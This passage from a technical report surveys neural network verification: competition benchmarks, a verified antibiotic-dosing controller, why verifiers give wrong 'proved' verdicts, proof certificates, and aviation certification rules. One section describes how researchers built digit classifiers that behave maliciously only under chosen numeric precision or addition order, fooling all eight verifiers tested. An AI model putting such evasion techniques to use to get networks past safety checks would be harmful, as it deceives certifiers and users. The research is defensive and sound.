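VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this type. One of them, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to prove that the certificate excludes all unsafe states and that the system cannot leave the region the certificate marks as safe. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six. A refutation shows that the certificate is invalid, but the controller may still be safe.

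The drone stability benchmark uses a Lyapunov function and six state variables. Each instance covers a ring of states,

c₁ < V(x) < c₂,

for two randomly chosen numbers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 instances and refuted 12. Ladner and colleagues list only 275 parameters for the network, yet PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples but no proofs. To show that the drone settles from anywhere in a region, the proved rings would have to cover it without gaps, and random rings need not do so.

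Certificates shift much of the work from the verifier to whoever has to find the certificate function. Developers can train a second network to serve as the certificate, but Fink and colleagues describe building valid certificates for large nonlinear networks as an open research problem. For systems with a handful of state variables, a certificate offers a stronger guarantee than reachability analysis that covers only a few seconds of operation.

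### Power grids

Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at low cost and no equipment exceeds its limits. Solving this optimisation problem exactly takes time, so researchers train networks to predict the solution from the current loads. The VNN-COMP benchmark on power flow contains nine such networks, with 22 to 402 inputs and 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. It checks four requirements:

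- The power flowing into and out of each junction balances.
- No transmission line carries more than its limit.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- Voltages stay within their range.

A predicted solution almost never balances exactly. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts, and the network's solution supplies 60 from a local generator and 39 through the lines, leaving the town one megawatt short. The property therefore allows a tolerance, and the verifier has to prove that the mismatch stays within it for all loads near a chosen starting point. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances, refuted six and left one undecided. Vibecheck proved 60 and found counterexamples to six, while PyRAT proved only 34.

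These are strong results for networks combined with sines, cosines and products. However, the benchmark contains no feedback. It treats each prediction separately and does not model how the grid moves from one operating point to the next, so a proof that every prediction is acceptable does not show that these transitions are acceptable.

An operator can also catch a bad prediction more simply, by checking the network's proposed solution against the four requirements with ordinary arithmetic. If the solution fails, the operator can run the conventional solver. A proof in advance is useful mainly if there would be no time to run the solver, or if the operator needs to know beforehand that the network will not fail under certain loads.

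### CERN's cooling tower

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has explored neural networks for several control tasks, including aligning the devices that clean the particle beam in its main accelerator. In one project, a network for a cooling tower approximates model predictive control, a conventional control method that repeatedly simulates possible futures and chooses the best plan.

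A CERN team verified selected properties of the cooling tower controller in 2023. Fink and colleagues explain one of them, which asks whether the controller can ever choose a fan speed within a given range. Since a verifier proves statements about all inputs, the engineers ask it to prove the opposite:

for every input x, the fan speed lies outside the range from v_min to v_max.

A counterexample is then good news, because it is an input for which the fan runs at the desired speed. A proof means the controller can never use that range, perhaps because of a fault in training. If a few test runs already produce a speed in the range, the engineers don't need a verifier.

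All the properties in the study concern how the network responds to inputs, without feedback from the tower. Checking them can reveal that a controller never uses part of its fan's range, but it can't show that the water stays below a temperature limit. To show that, CERN would need a model of the tower and one of the two methods above.

It would also need an exact requirement that the safety engineer, the control engineer and the formal methods expert all agree on. Fink and colleagues say these experts misunderstand each other because control engineers think in terms of convergence and stability, while formal methods experts write formulas about sequences of states. For example, "The temperature should stabilise around 30°C" could mean that it eventually stays within a degree of 30°C, or that it gets there within ten minutes. A controller that first lets the water reach 58°C could satisfy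 the first version. The tools add to the problem because each tends to support only the kinds of requirement common in the field it came from. CERN's long-term aim is a set of tools that safety and control engineers can use directly.

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not address neural networks in safety instrumented systems, the automatic systems that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. A plant could still use a network for everyday control and rely on a conventional system to shut the plant down at 60°C. The safety claim would then depend on the shutdown system, and verifying the network would mainly help to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

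### From a doctor's requirement to a solver's query

The difference between a requirement and the property a verifier checks is especially clear in medicine. A doctor might say that the level of a drug in the blood must never exceed a limit. Many verifiers accept only linear limits on a network's inputs and outputs, with no way to represent time or how a body absorbs a drug. Software also usually rescales a patient's weight before it reaches the network, subtracting the average weight and dividing by the typical spread, so 70 kg might become −0.36. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between real-world quantities and the network's numbers the "embedding gap". If the conversion is wrong, a proof can be correct but apply to different patients from the ones intended.

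Vehicle is a language designed to narrow this gap. An engineer writes the specification once, in ordinary units, and Vehicle translates it into queries for a verifier. It can also pass the result to a proof assistant, a proof checker of the same kind as Lean. This saves a lot of error-prone manual work, since a one-line definition of local robustness can turn into a couple of thousand lines in the first version of VNN-LIB.

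In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used Vehicle to connect a small network to a proof about a patient's treatment. The network, which has about 9,000 parameters, sets a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours based on the drug concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. The developers trained the network on simulated data from 50 patients.

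Their plant model treats the body as a single container that absorbs and removes the drug at constant rates. A dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the absorption rate, kₑ the elimination rate and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls.

Sirman and colleagues looked for a property of a single dose that would guarantee safety for the whole treatment. They found that at every decision, the current concentration c plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the limit. Suppose, with invented values, that kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. The peak then comes after 2.6 hours, and each milligram adds 0.0155 mg per litre. For a limit of 20 mg per litre, the property is

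c + 0.0155 × dose ≤ 20.

At a concentration of 8, the network may give at most 775 mg. The formula doesn't involve time or exponentials, so Marabou, the verifier in this study, can check it for every patient within the stated ranges, which include ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg and temperatures from 36.5 to 40°C. These ranges cover much more than boxes around test points.

The rest of the proof is in Rocq, a proof assistant. Doses are far enough apart that each one has passed its peak before the next, so the drug already in the blood only declines. The property limits the highest level the patient can reach before the next dose. The same reasoning applies at every later dose, however many there are. Reachability tools would have had to follow the concentration from dose to dose, and their overestimate would have grown along the way.

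Even with Vehicle, the developers had to change the property to suit the solver. Vehicle can't express the exponentials exactly, so they calculate upper and lower limits for them separately and leave Rocq to check these. Marabou couldn't handle the strict inequalities that arise when Vehicle turns "at most" into a search for a counterexample, so they replaced "at most" with "less than". The network must then always give a dose slightly above zero, which would take a patient who has already reached the limit over it. They therefore split the property in two. Above 99% of the limit, the network only has to keep the dose below a tiny value that the proof treats as zero.

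The theorem also doesn't cover any drug already in the blood at the start, because the paper defines the total concentration by adding up only the doses the controller has given. The same argument should cover that drug too, provided no earlier dose is still being absorbed.

Sirman and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Rocq accepts Marabou's verdict as an assumption, without a proof certificate that it could check, so a bug in the verifier or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the result.
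- Many systems may have no linear property of one network call that guarantees safety over time.
- Finding such a property and proving that it suffices takes a lot of expert work.
- They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients.

The last point matters because the proof covers only overdoses. A network that gave almost no antibiotic would pass.

The body model describes a drug that patients swallow, but hospitals treat severe infections with vancomycin through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof also relies on knowing each patient's rates and volume. If the volume in the example were 40 litres instead of 50, the 775 mg dose would add 15 mg per litre, and the total would peak at about 21, above the limit. An error in the blood test could also push the peak above the limit. Engineers could add a safety margin for both errors, but they would need clinical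 data to choose its size.

The Rocq proof applies to any method of choosing doses that satisfies the property, whether or not it uses a neural network. A developer could therefore let the network output a dose and have one line of ordinary code cap it at (20 − c)/0.0155. The overdose theorem would then hold for any network, including one that doctors retrain every month, without anyone having to run Marabou. Verifying the network would still show that the cap never changes a dose, which could reassure a doctor that the treatment will follow the network's plan.

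## When a "proved" verdict is wrong

Sirman and colleagues' proof about antibiotic doses relies on an unchecked verdict from Marabou, and most of the other proofs so far also depend on trusting a verifier. A "proved" verdict can be wrong because the verifier contains a bug, because it makes rounding errors, or because the program in the product computes a slightly different function from the network the verifier analysed, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

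### How the errors arise

The two-neuron network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows what a bug can do. Its true maximum is 2, and a verifier bounds each neuron from above with the line (z + 2)/2. Suppose a programmer forgets the constant and writes z/2. The tool then calculates

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 = x1 ≤ 1,

and declares a limit of 1.5 proved, although the input (1, 0) gives 2. A few test runs would expose this mistake. A smaller one, in the rule for a rarely used operation, could survive for years because the bounds would still look plausible.

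Rounding errors inside the verifier are usually tiny, but a proof can depend on them. The 32-bit format that most neural network software uses by default keeps about seven decimal digits. If the exact upper bound is 2.50000001 and the limit is 2.5, a tool using this format stores the bound as 2.5 and wrongly declares the property proved. Tools can prevent this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down to keep them valid. Tools that pass problems to a general optimisation program can also be affected by that program's errors. Zombori and colleagues built a network in 2021 to exploit these errors, and *No Soundness in the Real World* reports that the verifiers MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly gave wrong verdicts on it.

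Rounding also affects the deployed program, where the result can depend on the order of additions. The 32-bit floating-point format can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged.

| Calculation, from left to right | 32-bit result | 64-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order in which they are added. That order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. If a verifier that calculates exactly gets 1 but the program computes 0, the verifier's result is correct for the mathematical network but wrong for the program.

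### Networks that react to where they run

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for interval arithmetic with careful rounding. Interval bounds do hold for the deployed program if the verifier uses the same precision and adds the numbers in the same order. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

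To show that this gap is exploitable, the researchers took a classifier of handwritten digits and inserted components that react to numerical precision or to the order in which numbers are added. The altered network behaves normally except in the environment the attacker has chosen, where its accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. They gave the altered networks to eight verifiers, with 100 test images each. A practically sound verifier would not have proved robustness for any of the images.

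| What the network reacts to | Verifiers that it misled |
|---|---|
| Precision | all eight |
| Order of additions, easiest version | none |
| Order of additions, harder version | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of additions, hardest version | all eight |

The other four verifiers were DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. Szász and colleagues think these four caught the harder version by luck, for example because their bounds were wider. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are core methods of α,β-CROWN.

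The hardest version is partly a theoretical threat. The researchers tried eight combinations of software library, processor type and number of inputs processed together, and none triggered its hidden behaviour. The precision result matters more in practice, because a developer could easily verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and ship it in 32-bit.

### Networks that nobody has tampered with

For an ordinary network, a rough calculation suggests that the danger is small. Each 32-bit addition changes the result by at most about 0.000006%. If a neuron adds 1,000 terms whose sizes total 10, the rounding error is at most about

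1,000 × 10 × 0.00000006 = 0.0006,

and usually much less, since the errors partly cancel. Later layers can magnify it, so engineers would have to follow the error through the whole network. But a proof with a comfortable margin should survive, and engineers can create a margin by proving a stricter limit than they need, such as 2.4 instead of 2.5. The manipulated networks defeat this reasoning because they add and subtract numbers so large that the rounding error is as big as a normal signal. Ordinary training has little reason to produce such sums.

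Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) are more worried, writing in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that numerical discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce. However, they support this with the same two works they cite for attacks by an adversary who understands the numerics. Szász and colleagues mention one result in which reordering the operations, without tampering with the network, was enough to create misclassified inputs. Such inputs presumably lie very close to the boundary between two labels, where a useful robustness proof would have little or no margin anyway.

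Shorter number formats make the problem more serious. Google's 16-bit BFloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change each stored number by up to 0.4%. A manufacturer that ships a network in this format should verify that version, or prove that its outputs stay close to those of the original. Deliberate manipulation is also a realistic concern if the network comes from an outside supplier.

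A property with no margin for rounding error can fail on any hardware. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A bearing-life estimator that used this function could therefore break the rule that more wear must never raise the predicted life. A violation this small would not endanger anyone, but the engineers would need to add a tolerance to the requirement before anyone could prove it for the deployed code.

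### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues counted the incorrect results of every tool in the regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
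| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | generated camera images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

The count mixes false proofs with claimed violations that lack a valid counterexample. Such claims are much less dangerous than false proofs because a user can run the network on the counterexample and notice the problem. They make up most of Agate's total. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. He has since fixed it. In many cases Agate was probably right that the property was false. On collision avoidance, for instance, it received 46 penalties, and 47 of the properties are false. But on the power grid benchmark, it claimed violations of at least eight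 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

Ladner and colleagues give no cause for the other tools' errors, but a new rule for checking counterexamples may explain some of them. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the two-neuron network has a maximum output of 2, so the property y ≤ 2.00005 is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 0) would still pass as a counterexample.

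Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated set, so an input that falls outside it by a rounding error is now invalid. Such inputs could account for some of NeuralSAT's penalties. The organisers run the network on the input in a fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and can show that another tool's proof is false. If the output violates it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. The rule does not settle every borderline case, because the organisers' program also rounds.

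The count of false proofs is only a minimum, since the other tools may have missed some counterexamples. SobolBox, for example, relies on sampling and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the organisers credited 204 of them as proofs. On the generated camera images, SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, one more than any actual verifier. ACT's 200 unchallenged proofs on vision transformers may also include false ones.

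### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks address this by including properties with known answers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, in which some properties have counterexamples that the designers hid from the usual search methods. This tests the most dangerous situation, in which falsification finds no counterexample and only a sound verifier would avoid a false proof.

SuperSimple's basic search found none of the hidden counterexamples among the 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. PyRAT found only seven, but it made no errors and left 39 instances undecided, as a sound tool should when it can't find the answer. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty in the competition on this benchmark, which came from its own team.

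SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, converts 100 logic puzzles into networks with up to 100 inputs. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and Manino knows which. A solution corresponds to a counterexample, so the property is false for exactly those 50. One half of each network computes whether the puzzle's clauses hold. The other half rules out inputs between 0 and 1. For an input x between 0 and 1, a function that can do this is

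g(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5),

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between. The property requires a counterexample to have no positive value here. At x = 0.00001, g is also 0.00001, so whether this input counts depends on the tolerance rule.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, answered all 100 instances correctly. That is reassuring but weak evidence. If a tool gave a false proof for one false property in 20, at random, it would still get through the 50 false ones without an error 8% of the time. Both benchmarks also use only simple layers, so they can't reveal a bug in the rules for attention or max pooling. The organisers did not yet use the known answers for scoring in 2026, but plan to explore this.

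### Verifying the code itself

The most direct way to close the gap between the network and the deployed program is to verify the program itself. Software verifiers already check ordinary code, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 tasks written in C. The tasks range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

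The correct answers are known in advance. For some small functions, Manino and colleagues found them by trying every possible input, which is feasible because a 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible values. For most of the larger tasks, they designed the network so that the answer followed from its construction.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Mathematical functions such as tanh, whose exact behaviour varies between C libraries, could have caused part of the difficulty, but supplying explicit code for these functions made little difference.

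The tools may get better now that developers have a benchmark to test them on. Most of them improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of the benchmark came out, although the second version has had a more moderate effect. For now, an engineer can use the tools to check an activation function or perhaps a single layer, but not a complete network of useful size.

### Certificates that a small program can check

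Proof certificates are a better remedy for bugs and rounding errors inside the verifier. The verifier can output a record of its reasoning, which a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this method for Marabou.

To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the two-neuron network, suppose that some input gives an output of at least 2.5, and show that this is impossible in every case. Three equations are available:

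y − h1 − h2 = 0, always
h1 − x1 − x2 = 0, if the first neuron is on
h2 − x1 + x2 = 0, if the second neuron is on

For each case, the certificate lists the number by which to multiply each equation before adding them up.

| Case | Multipliers | Sum of the equations | Smallest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | 1, 0, 0 | y − h1 − h2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 |
| First on, second off | 1, 1, 0 | y − h2 − x1 − x2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
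| Both on | 1, 1, 1 | y − 2x1 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |

The left-hand side would have to be zero but is at least 0.5, so no such input exists. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear conditions of a case contradict each other. The verifier needs a complicated search to find the cases and multipliers, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, then multiply and add. If a rounding error caused a mistake in the verifier's proof, the checker doesn't find the contradiction and warns the user.

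As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the user then has to trust the checker. Marabou's own checker is an ordinary C++ program that also rounds numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, a system that combines a programming language with a proof assistant (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). Their checker calculates with exact numbers, and they proved that it accepts a certificate only if no counterexample exists.

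They tested it on a vehicle collision predictor with 137 ReLU neurons and a robot controller with 32. The checker accepted all 456 certificates they tried, each smaller than 5 MB. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds per property on average, and the Imandra checker took another 25 to 27 seconds. Marabou's own checker took at most a few hundredths of a second on average, so nearly all the extra time goes toward stronger assurance. That delay is minor for a final safety argument, but it would be a nuisance during development.

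Certificate size is a bigger obstacle. Each case needs its own entry, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. If a method always produced short certificates, NP would equal coNP, which may well be false. Certificates must also justify intermediate bounds, such as h2 ≤ 2 in the first row of the table. Marabou records many of these bounds and never uses most of them.

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues trace which intermediate bounds the final contradictions depend on and delete the rest. They also delete a bound if the contradiction still holds without it. In the example, each contradiction has 0.5 to spare, so a bound that improved the total by only 0.3 would be unnecessary. The table shows averages for four of their six benchmarks.

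| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Certificate entries before | Entries after | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 s → 295 s | 66 s → 8 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 s → 93 s | 14 s → 3 s |
| Image classifier (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 s → 1,583 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |
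| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 14.7 s → 14.9 s | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |

These averages cover only the problems that every version of the method solved. On collision avoidance, the original version settled 123 of 180 properties and ran out of memory on the other 57, even with 16 GB. The simplest form of the new method never ran out of memory and settled 151 within a limit of five hours per property. The checking times are for Marabou's own checker, not the one in Imandra.

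### Checking a verifier's rules

Another approach is to check the verifier's rules once instead of checking every proof. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which does this automatically. A developer describes the rules in a special language, in which the whole DeepPoly method takes about 20 lines. ProveSound then uses a logic solver to check whether any rule can produce an invalid bound. For the faulty line z/2 from the earlier example, the solver could return z = 2, where ReLU gives 2 but the line gives only 1. A successful check applies to networks of any architecture and size, with no extra computation per proof.

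But ProveSound checks the mathematics, not the code that implements it. If the developer describes the right line and a programmer mistypes it in the actual verifier, ProveSound won't catch the mistake. Singh and colleagues explain that libraries such as auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN depends on, are too large and complex to verify this way.

### Are the fastest tools checkable?

An independent program cannot yet check the proofs of the competition's top tools. Marabou, whose proofs can be checked, did not take part in 2026. Ladner and colleagues' descriptions of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck mention no certificates, and the organisers call requiring them a longer-term goal. The largest network in Isac and colleagues' experiments has 1,750 ReLU neurons, and the largest that Desmartin and colleagues tested with the Imandra checker has 137. By comparison, α,β-CROWN proved 18 properties of VGG16, which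 has more than 13 million neurons.

The gap may narrow. Marabou is no longer the only tool with certificates, because Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who develop NeuralSAT, have published a method for generating and checking proofs. In principle, the slopes and multipliers that α,β-CROWN tunes could also serve as a certificate. A simple program could use their final values to recalculate the bound for each case with careful rounding, without repeating the search for those values. It would still have to process every case, which could take a long time for a proof with millions of them.

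Rounding involves a similar trade-off. PyRAT's rounding guarantee does not cover GPUs, and PyRAT competed on a machine with one. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, but their analysis suggests that even careful rounding covers the deployed program only if the verifier also knows the order of that program's operations. An embedded controller that runs one fixed program on one processor core could meet this condition, but a server that spreads the work across a GPU probably could not. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of decimal places, is another option because its rounding errors have a known limit.

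For a network with a few hundred neurons, a team can therefore use a fast tool during development and produce certificates for the final version. For a large image network, the best available check is to run a second verifier. Agreement is reassuring only if the two tools are independent, and SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, both use auto_LiRPA. Verifiers can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption, as when Szász and colleagues misled eight verifiers with the same network. A manufacturer using such proofs as evidence would have to address these weaknesses during tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its purpose.

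## What certification rules ask for and what has been accepted

Qualifying a verifier is worth the effort only if an authority will give certification credit for its proofs, meaning that it accepts them as meeting a stated objective. No approved aviation product is publicly known to have earned such credit for a proof about a neural network, and no aviation rule in force requires such a proof. Regulators treat formal methods as a possible way to meet some of their objectives, but the documents that could settle the role of formal methods are still drafts.

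### How aviation approves ordinary software

Developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C, which assigns each piece of software a level according to the harm its failure could do. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains that the levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D.

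Most of these objectives concern the link between requirements and code. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning if it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The developer breaks this into detailed requirements, writes code that compares the height with 500 and checks the gear, and records which lines implement which requirement. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If a line never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

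Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proof as evidence in this process. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers of conventional software replace some tests with formal analysis. A company that wants credit for a proof about a neural network still has to show what the proof establishes about a program that nobody wrote line by line.

### Why a trained network does not fit

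The 500-foot rule cannot be traced to any weight in a network. Structural coverage doesn't work either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. In the two-neuron network from the first section, one run at (1, 0) executes every addition and both ReLU functions, so coverage would be 100% after testing only one point in the square of inputs.

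Losing coverage matters because coverage was the main way to find unintended behaviour. Verifiers could help fill this gap, which is probably the best argument for giving proofs credit towards certification. Clavière presents the proved limit on a network's error as a way to ensure that it has no unintended behaviours, since a network that stays close to its reference function everywhere in its domain can't behave strangely between test points.

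Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, where it may behave slightly differently. EASA's guidance asks them to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. After any later change of hardware or software platform, developers must analyse which evidence still holds. A proof about the trained network therefore applies to the converted network only with an additional argument about the conversion. The rounding errors discussed in the previous section are relevant to that argument.

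### What EASA asks for

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a set of activities meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Its concept paper for machine learning, Issue 02 of March 2024, sets out the objectives. Three of them are closest to what verifiers do:

- **Stability:** small changes to an input, such as sensor noise, must not change the output too much.
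- **Robustness:** the network must also behave acceptably in adverse or unusual conditions.
- **Generalisation:** the developer must give quantified limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data.

A proof of local robustness is most relevant to the first objective, but it holds only around the points where someone has run the verifier. The second objective covers conditions such as fog or a failing sensor, whose input sets are hard to specify. For the third, Bezzecchi and colleagues expect a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, which can include robustness guarantees.

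Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods, runtime monitors and automatically generated test data among the techniques "being explored as acceptable means of compliance". Werner and colleagues note that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use. EASA describes its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives that "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and it calls the methods listed there "anticipated" means of compliance. EASA's joint project with Collins Aerospace and the MLEAP study both informed this guidance, but neither made any verifier an accepted method.

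EASA reports in its AI roadmap that certification projects already use its concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for a single project to fill a gap in the general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. At first, EASA accepts only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in components at level A or B.

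EASA is preparing binding rules on AI. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed regulation on the subject. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The package also contains acceptable means of compliance and guidance, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

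Even the final text is unlikely to make verifiers compulsory. In European aviation law, an acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way to meet a requirement, and an applicant may propose another. If EASA recognised formal methods as an acceptable means, a company could use a proof without first negotiating whether proofs count, but a competitor could still choose tests and a fallback system.

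EASA's recent publications give no sign that verifiers have become a priority. In June, EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and control of the training data as parts of AI assurance but does not mention formal methods. That paper is a short overview, so the omission is weak evidence.

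### The unfinished joint standard

A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE has been working since 2019 on a standard that industry hopes will be the equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If both EASA and the FAA recognise it, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence for both regulators.

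In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026. It was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. The accompanying collection of use cases, planned for the second quarter of 2026, now has a target date of June 2027. These worked examples could have shown applicants whether and how a verifier's proof fits into an approval.

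The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service. It will go no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. The committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking, and the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the finished network. The FAA's focus on the finished network suits verifiers better, since a proof is evidence about that network and doesn't depend on how the developer trained it.

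### The FAA's characteristics and the first accepted network

The FAA has no general rules for machine learning and prefers to learn from individual projects. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence. The table lists each characteristic alongside what current verifiers could contribute.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means | Possible contribution of a verifier |
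|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Little, since running the network on the data is enough |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Limits on the output over a stated set of inputs |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | A worst-case limit, if a reference function exists |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | None |
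| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes | A proved limit, at least locally |
| Data completeness | Data that cover the valid inputs | None directly |

A verifier could contribute most to behaviour, expected error and sensitivity, but no applicant could satisfy the FAA with proofs alone.

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests a fuel-efficient or otherwise optimal altitude to the pilot, is the project that has got furthest. It uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on a method for showing compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle new questions in a project.

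Bezzecchi and colleagues say Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements. They don't mention a verifier's proof. The issue paper may contain more, but such documents are usually confidential. An issue paper is also an agreement on method that comes before product approval.

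A proof looks feasible here because the network imitates a known calculation. Collins also has the expertise, having worked on verification with EASA. If the FAA accepted tests and documentation, it was probably because level D doesn't require more. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the company chose a modest function "to test the certification path itself" and worked with the FAA for over a year. Both accounts come at least partly from Collins, which has an interest in presenting the route as open, but they still show that an authority can accept a network without a proof.

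The FAA is also exploring a different form of argument. In a technical report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply "Overarching Properties" to a system that uses AI to line an aircraft up with the runway. This approach replaces a long list of objectives with three broad claims that the developer argues for: the specified behaviour is what people want, the system behaves as specified, and anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. A verifier could support the second claim and perhaps the third, but engineers still have to argue for the first, which is the specification problem again.

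### The runway-sign classifier

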